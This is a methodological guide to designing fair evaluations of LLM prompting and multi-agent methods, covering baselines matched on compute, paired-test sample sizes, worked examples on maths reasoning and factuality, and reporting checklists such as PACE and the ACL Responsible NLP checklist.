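1. Write the claim in one sentence that names the kind of question, the kind of model and the procedure to beat. "Improves reasoning" is too vague to fail. "Solves more competition problems than a vote that uses as many tokens" can fail. Decide also on the smallest gain that would matter.
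2. List the other explanations for a gain, such as extra tokens, a clearer answer format, memorised answers or more refusals.
3. Choose questions on which the claim could turn out to be false. The model has to get enough of them wrong, and they shouldn't all share a feature that makes them easy. Bean and colleagues give the example of calculator-free exams such as AIME, whose writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good score on them says little about problems with larger numbers.
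4. Choose one baseline for each explanation on the list.
5. Fix the budget, the tuning effort and the analysis, including the one comparison that will decide the claim.
6. Run the method and the baselines on the same questions with the same scoring script.
7. Release every answer along with the totals, so that other people can count the questions the method fixed and broke.

The fifth step matters most when a team tries many versions of its method. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 multi-agent designs that had no real advantage. Ignoring the search produced a false gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a nested procedure. Such a procedure normally involves choosing the design on some questions and testing it on others.

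Santos (2026), an independent researcher, followed most of these steps in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*. Santos studied how many agents should share the work of deciding which sales tax applies to a cross-border invoice. Santos set three criteria for failure in advance, tuned the single-agent baseline and, in one comparison, gave it as many tokens as the multi-agent system. The single agent scored 6.5 points lower, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Santos therefore had to report, under the criteria, that a larger prompt budget could still explain the multi-agent system's advantage.

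The experiment's weak point was its small number of cases, since each design ran five times on the same 40 invoices. The invoices are synthetic and a program labels them, so running each design once on 200 different invoices would have taken about the same effort and probably given a narrower interval.

### Tests for four common claims

| Claim | Questions | Deciding comparison | Result that supports the claim |
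|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | New multi-step problems that the model solves 40–80% of the time | Self-consistency with at least as many tokens | More problems solved |
| Cheaper reasoning | The same | The usual procedure at several token budgets | Fewer tokens, and a loss of accuracy below a margin set in advance |
| Fewer invented facts | Obscure facts with short answers, plus questions about things that don't exist | The same model with a confidence threshold, at equal coverage | More right answers, and no more inventions about nonexistent things |
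| Better detection of errors | The tested models' own answers, with labels that people have checked | Answer length, token probability and asking the model directly | A higher AUC than the best of these, on several models |

### How many questions

The paired test uses only the questions that one procedure gets right and the other gets wrong. Let $d$ be the share of such questions and $g$ the true gain. Each question scores +1 if only the method is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The scores have mean $g$ and variance $d - g^2$, so the measured gain over $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{(d-g^2)/n}$.

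An experiment has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of giving a significant result when the gain is real. For that, $g$ has to be 2.80 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold, and another 0.84 so that four results in five fall above it. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d - g^2)}{g^2}.$$

For a 3-point gain and 15% disagreement, this is 7.85 × 0.1491 / 0.0009, or about 1,300 questions. Other cases:

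| True gain (points) | 5% disagreement | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 11,800 | 23,500 |
| 3 | 430 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 150 | 460 | 930 |
| 10 | not possible | 110 | 230 |

A disagreement rate of 15% is realistic for two ways of prompting one model. Tran and Kiela's single agent and sequential agents disagreed on 17% of questions with Gemini and 13% with Qwen. Smaller interventions change fewer answers. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found disagreement of only 2.5–7.5% when researchers added evidence to the input of video question-answering models. A 3.0-point gain there was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from a method that changed more answers. A pilot on 200 separate questions estimates the disagreement rate $d$ to within about 5 points.

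A test that is too small also exaggerates the gains it finds. With 500 questions and 15% disagreement, a real 3-point gain reaches significance only about 41% of the time. The measured gain must be at least 3.4 points to be significant, so every significant gain is larger than the real one.

Standard sample-size calculators can lead to too few questions for a paired comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. Comparing them requires 1,028 questions, but three of five common formulas and tools lead to 515 if the user applies a textbook correction for pairing to their output. Ignoring the pairing can instead lead to more questions than necessary. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many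 questions as the paired test.

A benchmark needs more questions when they come in groups. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among its top ten models. Treating the 14 subjects as groups raised the number of such pairs to six. Similarly, 1,300 questions from 100 templates carry less information than 1,300 unrelated questions.

Claims that a method reasons with less compute and no loss of accuracy tend to need the largest samples. The paper has to rule out an accuracy loss larger than its stated margin. Reporting no significant drop isn't enough, because a small enough test can miss a drop of any size. If two procedures are equally accurate and disagree on 15% of questions, ruling out a 2-point loss takes about 2,900 questions.

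### When a comparison can confirm or rule out a gain

A method and its baseline rarely use exactly the same amount of compute. To account for this, PACE, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's framework for evaluating multi-agent systems, requires researchers to first declare which resources they will compare, such as tokens or waiting time.

- Beating a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource confirms a gain over that baseline.
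- A baseline that used no more of any declared resource, and scored at least as well, rules out a gain.
- Any other result leaves the question open.

The conclusion of a comparison can depend on which resources the researchers choose to match. For example, a debate and a vote might each use 5,400 tokens, but the debate takes 20 seconds and the vote takes 5. A win for the debate confirms a gain if the researchers declared that only tokens had to match, but it leaves the question open if they also declared time, because the vote had less time. Researchers therefore have to declare the resources before they see the scores.

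Of the 516 published multi-agent configurations in the PACE audit, 51 were ahead under this rule, 356 were not, and 109 were undetermined. These counts appear to be based only on the sign of the difference, so some configurations will have been classified by chance. A new experiment should report a confidence interval with the verdict.

The rule doesn't establish why a method won. To show that the content of agents' messages matters, researchers also need a placebo, such as messages of the same length about other questions. In the PACE experiment on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 56.7% and the placebo 55.0%, a difference of about four questions out of 250.

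### A prompting method, worked through

Suppose a team has a prompting method in which a model solves a maths problem, checks each step in a second call and rewrites the solution in a third. This takes about 5,000 tokens per problem, five times as many as one chain of thought. The team claims that models solve more competition problems this way than by majority vote over five chains of thought, which uses about the same number of tokens. The team considers 3 percentage points the smallest gain worth finding.

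The models have to fail often enough to leave room for improvement, and size doesn't reliably predict how often they will. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.1% on MATH-500, while R1-Distill-7B, a model of the same size, scored 94.1%. R1-Distill-7B had more room to improve on two harder sets, scoring 67.3% on OlympiadBench and 40.1% on Minerva. The team should try several open models on 200 pilot problems and keep two, from different developers, that score between 40% and 75% with a plain chain of thought. Using different developers reduces the risk that the result depends on one company's training data.

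The test problems should be newer than both models. One contest supplies only a few dozen, so the team will have to collect problems from many contests, which is easier if the models are already a year old. If the team finds only 300 new problems, it can add 1,000 from an older set and report results on the two sets separately. The gain on the 300 new problems would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which is small enough to expose a large gain that depends on memory but too large to confirm a 3-point gain.

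The baselines for each model are:

| Run | Tokens per problem | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 200 | The problems don't need written steps |
| One chain of thought | 1,000 | Any written reasoning helps as much |
| Vote of five | 5,000 | The same tokens help as much without checking |
| Vote of six | 6,000 | The method used more tokens than planned |

Six samples per problem are enough to fill the last three rows, because the first sample serves as the single chain, the first five as the smaller vote, and all six as the larger one. The vote of six is included in case the method uses more tokens than a vote of five. If the method averages 5,300 tokens, for example, beating a vote of five would no longer confirm a gain, though failing to beat it could still rule one out.

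Before the main run, the team tries ten wordings of the method's prompt and ten of the chain-of-thought prompt on the pilot problems. Both methods get the same answer format and a generous output limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend keeping each model's tuned temperature fixed across tasks and using a scoring script that recognises equivalent expressions.

Suppose that on 1,300 problems the first model solves 66% with the method and 63% with the vote of six. The method solves 117 problems that the vote misses and misses 78 that the vote solves, so $z = 39/\sqrt{195} = 2.8$. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points. The team can claim a gain over voting, but not one of at least 3 points.

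If the method had scored 63% and the vote of five 63.5%, the interval would run from −2.6 to +1.6 points. That would rule out the 3-point gain the team was looking for, though a 1-point gain would remain possible.

Requiring a significant result on both models would reduce power. If each test has 80% power and their results are independent, both will succeed only about 64% of the time, and restoring 80% overall would take about 1,700 problems. An alternative that needs fewer problems is to choose one model in advance for the deciding test and use the other to check whether the effect is in the same direction.

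The main run uses about 15 million tokens per model, and tuning uses another 12 million. Running and tuning both models costs about $53 in total at $1 per million tokens, or about $530 at $10.

### A factuality method, worked through

If a method has a model check its own answers to factual questions and withdraw the doubtful ones, the simplest baseline is a one-sentence instruction to answer only if it is sure. A stronger baseline uses as many tokens as the method to sample several answers, groups them by meaning, and returns an answer from the largest group, or declines if that group is small. This controls for both extra samples and extra refusals, either of which could explain the method's gains.

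Suppose the results on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified are:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, greedy decoding | 550 | 450 | 0 |
| Told to answer only if sure | 500 | 330 | 170 |
| Samples with a threshold | 470 | 230 | 300 |
| Proposed method | 490 | 210 | 300 |

A paper that compared only the first and last rows would report that the method cut errors by more than half. But at equal coverage, the method has only 20 more right answers than the threshold. If only the method is right on 70 questions and only the threshold is right on 50, then $z = 20/\sqrt{120} = 1.8$, which isn't significant. Establishing a 2-point gain at this level of disagreement would take about 2,350 questions, so the team would need a second dataset.

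Because the team sets the threshold on separate questions, coverage on the test questions will differ slightly from 700. The team can bring it to exactly 700 by adding or dropping the answers whose confidence is closest to the threshold, without knowing which answers are correct.

The scorer also needs to be checked for errors that affect one system more than the other, because its overall agreement with people doesn't measure this difference. Suppose each system gives 480 right answers, and a judge model wrongly rejects 4% of the method's short answers and 10% of the baseline's longer ones. The judge would count 461 right answers for the method and 432 for the baseline, a false gain of 29 answers, which is larger than the 20 in the table.

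Detecting such a difference from a random sample would take about 280 right answers from each system. It's more efficient to have people label both answers to the 120 questions on which the judge found only one system right, without telling them which system wrote which answer. They should also label a random 100 of the other 880. If they find that the judge made more than one or two mistakes there that affect the comparison, they should label the rest, because 3 in 100 would mean about 26 in the 880.

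*LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting standard for language models used as judges, calls for details of the judge model, the cost and examples of all final prompts. Human labels need similar documentation. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed how researchers run human evaluations of long texts and recommended more transparent and reproducible reporting.

### Checklists and reporting standards

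PACE also includes a card with seven items for a paper to report:

1. The kind of baseline: a greedy pass, a vote over samples, a baseline with a shared budget, or a whole curve of accuracy against cost.
2. Six resources for both systems, and whether the researchers matched them: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools.
3. The tokens of every call, including system prompts and repeated messages.
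4. Whether the baseline had at least as much of the declared resources, or no more.
5. The gap between the system and sampling without communication at the same cost, with a 95% interval.
6. How the evidence is divided among agents, whether both sides have the same tools, which models and random seeds the researchers used, and the logs for each question.
7. The compute spent on searching for the design, including designs that failed.

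The minimum version is the first two items plus the core of the third and fifth. Researchers leave unmeasured resources blank instead of estimating them.

In ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, authors state the compute used in all experiments, the results of their search for good settings, which data they tuned on, and whether a score is an average, a maximum or a single run. No question covers the baseline's strength or budget, so authors could answer every question properly and still compare a 5,000-token method with a 1,000-token baseline. PACE would reveal that mismatch, but its card has no item on contamination, headroom or the effort put into the baseline's prompt.

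Adding three items to the conference checklist would cover much of what is missing: how many tokens the method and the baseline each used per question, how many prompts the authors tried for each, and how many wrong answers the method corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

How strict a checklist is also depends on who enforces it. ACL Rolling Review accepts a justified "no", but rejects submissions without review if they systematically omit details or justifications. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers now include the completed checklist as an appendix, so readers can check the answers. NeurIPS's *paper information checklist* accepts excessive computation as a reason to omit error bars. That reason makes sense for an expensive training run but rarely applies to a prompting paper, because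 the paired interval can be computed from answers already collected.

Most other recent standards cover how to record an experiment rather than how to design one. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), for software engineering research, requires the exact prompts, the date and time of the run, and the model version where applicable. *EvalCards* (2025) organises this kind of information around reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines information about benchmarks, runs and models in one record, and its developers have applied it to 101,843 results.

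Evaluation records need improving. Better records would make unfair comparisons easier to spot, though they wouldn't correct them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined published evaluations in fields such as medicine and law and found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The paper proposes a 13-item checklist. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve papers on how fully they described their evaluations. They averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none reported costs. The sample is small, and the paper expresses doubt about its scoring scheme.

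A careful experiment may also show no gain, and such results are hard to publish. NeurIPS (2026) has a category for negative results, but a paper in it must be surprising and offer deeper analysis than a report of a failed experiment. A team that finds its prompt no better than a vote will usually have to explain why to interest reviewers.

### When the old benchmarks are reasonable

GSM8K and MATH still suit models that get many of the problems wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for instance, scored 57.5% on MATH-500 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. The full MATH test set of 5,000 problems is better for measuring small gains, since it can detect a difference of about 1.5 points when two methods disagree on 15% of the problems. However, Lightman and colleagues' training data contains 4,500 of those problems, so the full set is safe only for models that weren't trained on that data. Contamination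 remains a concern with the Qwen models in any case.

Saturated benchmarks are useful for checking that a change has done no harm, because measuring a fall in accuracy doesn't require headroom. If a steering method makes answers more truthful but lowers a model's GSM8K score from 97% to 94%, the model solves about 40 fewer problems than before. MMLU also works well for this purpose because it has 14,000 questions. If one version of the model is right and the other wrong on 5% of them, researchers can detect a change of about half a percentage point in either direction.

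A team can also use old benchmarks to test its own set-up. Before comparing anything new, the team can run a known baseline and check whether its score agrees with those others have obtained. This check could have revealed the low baseline in *Spurious Rewards* before training, in time to look for a better prompt. A paper can report such runs in an appendix without basing its claim on them.

TruthfulQA is still a sensible choice for studying misconceptions themselves, if models write free answers and the paper reports how many of them are both truthful and informative. Its 817 questions are enough to detect a difference of about 4 points between two methods that disagree on 15% of the questions.

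### Cost, changing models and the number of baselines

Even a small group that can test a prompting method can usually run the main baseline too. Judging by the worked example, a proper vote takes about as much compute as the method itself. For training methods, every extra baseline may require another training run, so it makes more sense to train fewer variants and evaluate them well than to train many and test each on 30 problems.

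Developers update or withdraw commercial models. The method and its baselines should therefore run in the same few days, with their calls interleaved, so that an update affects both. At least one model should have downloadable weights, so that others can repeat the test later. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found that studies in its field reported the model version much more often than they reported the date of the experiment or included an open model as a baseline. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) argues that good reporting makes claims possible to audit, even though it can't remove the randomness of these models.

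Saving the answers also lets later researchers apply a better scoring script or a different penalty for errors, even years after the model has gone. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a standard for publishing the full records of agents' runs, points out that researchers can't use an experiment to answer new questions if only its scores survive.

An older open model may seem irrelevant by the time the paper appears. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best ones available at the time, and they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. Researchers can address both problems by naming the model in the abstract and adding a smaller run on a current one. A method that corrects a weak model's mistakes is still useful to people who run that model.

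The last objection is that there is always another baseline to add. A team can leave out any baseline that doesn't test an explanation on the list from the second step. It needs to compare against the newest rival method only if the paper claims that its own method beats that rival or is the best available. Many baselines can also use the same runs, as in the table above, where the same six samples supplied three rows.

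### A version for a small budget

A student with one open model and a few dollars can still run a useful test of a prompting method:

- Collect 500 problems that the model solves roughly half the time, as new as possible, and set aside another 50 for tuning.
- Try three prompts for the method and three for the baseline on the 50.
- Run the method and a vote with at least as many tokens on the 500.
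- Report the problems fixed and broken, the interval and the tokens, and publish the answers.

With the 5,000-token method from the worked example, this experiment takes about 6 million tokens. At 15% disagreement, it has an 80% chance of detecting a 4.9-point gain, and the margin of error is about 3.4 points. If the method and the vote tie, the student can report that a gain of more than about 3.4 points is unlikely.

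Much smaller tests are rarely worth running. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that with 60 tasks, the paired test requires six corrected answers, a gain of 10 points. A method that truly improved 5% of tasks would pass that test only 7.9% of the time, and detecting the improvement reliably would take 157 tasks.

For debate methods, a vote over the agents' first-round answers takes even less compute, and PACE includes it in its minimum version. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, stopping after that vote would have saved 78.4% of the tokens and changed accuracy by −0.8 points, with an interval from −5.1 to +3.4.

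The student can save more by checking the results after the first 200 problems and giving up if the method is behind, which can't create a false gain. But stopping as soon as the result becomes significant can create one, because each look is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. In Kotawala's leaderboard analysis, a test that remains valid under constant checking needed a threshold about twice as high.
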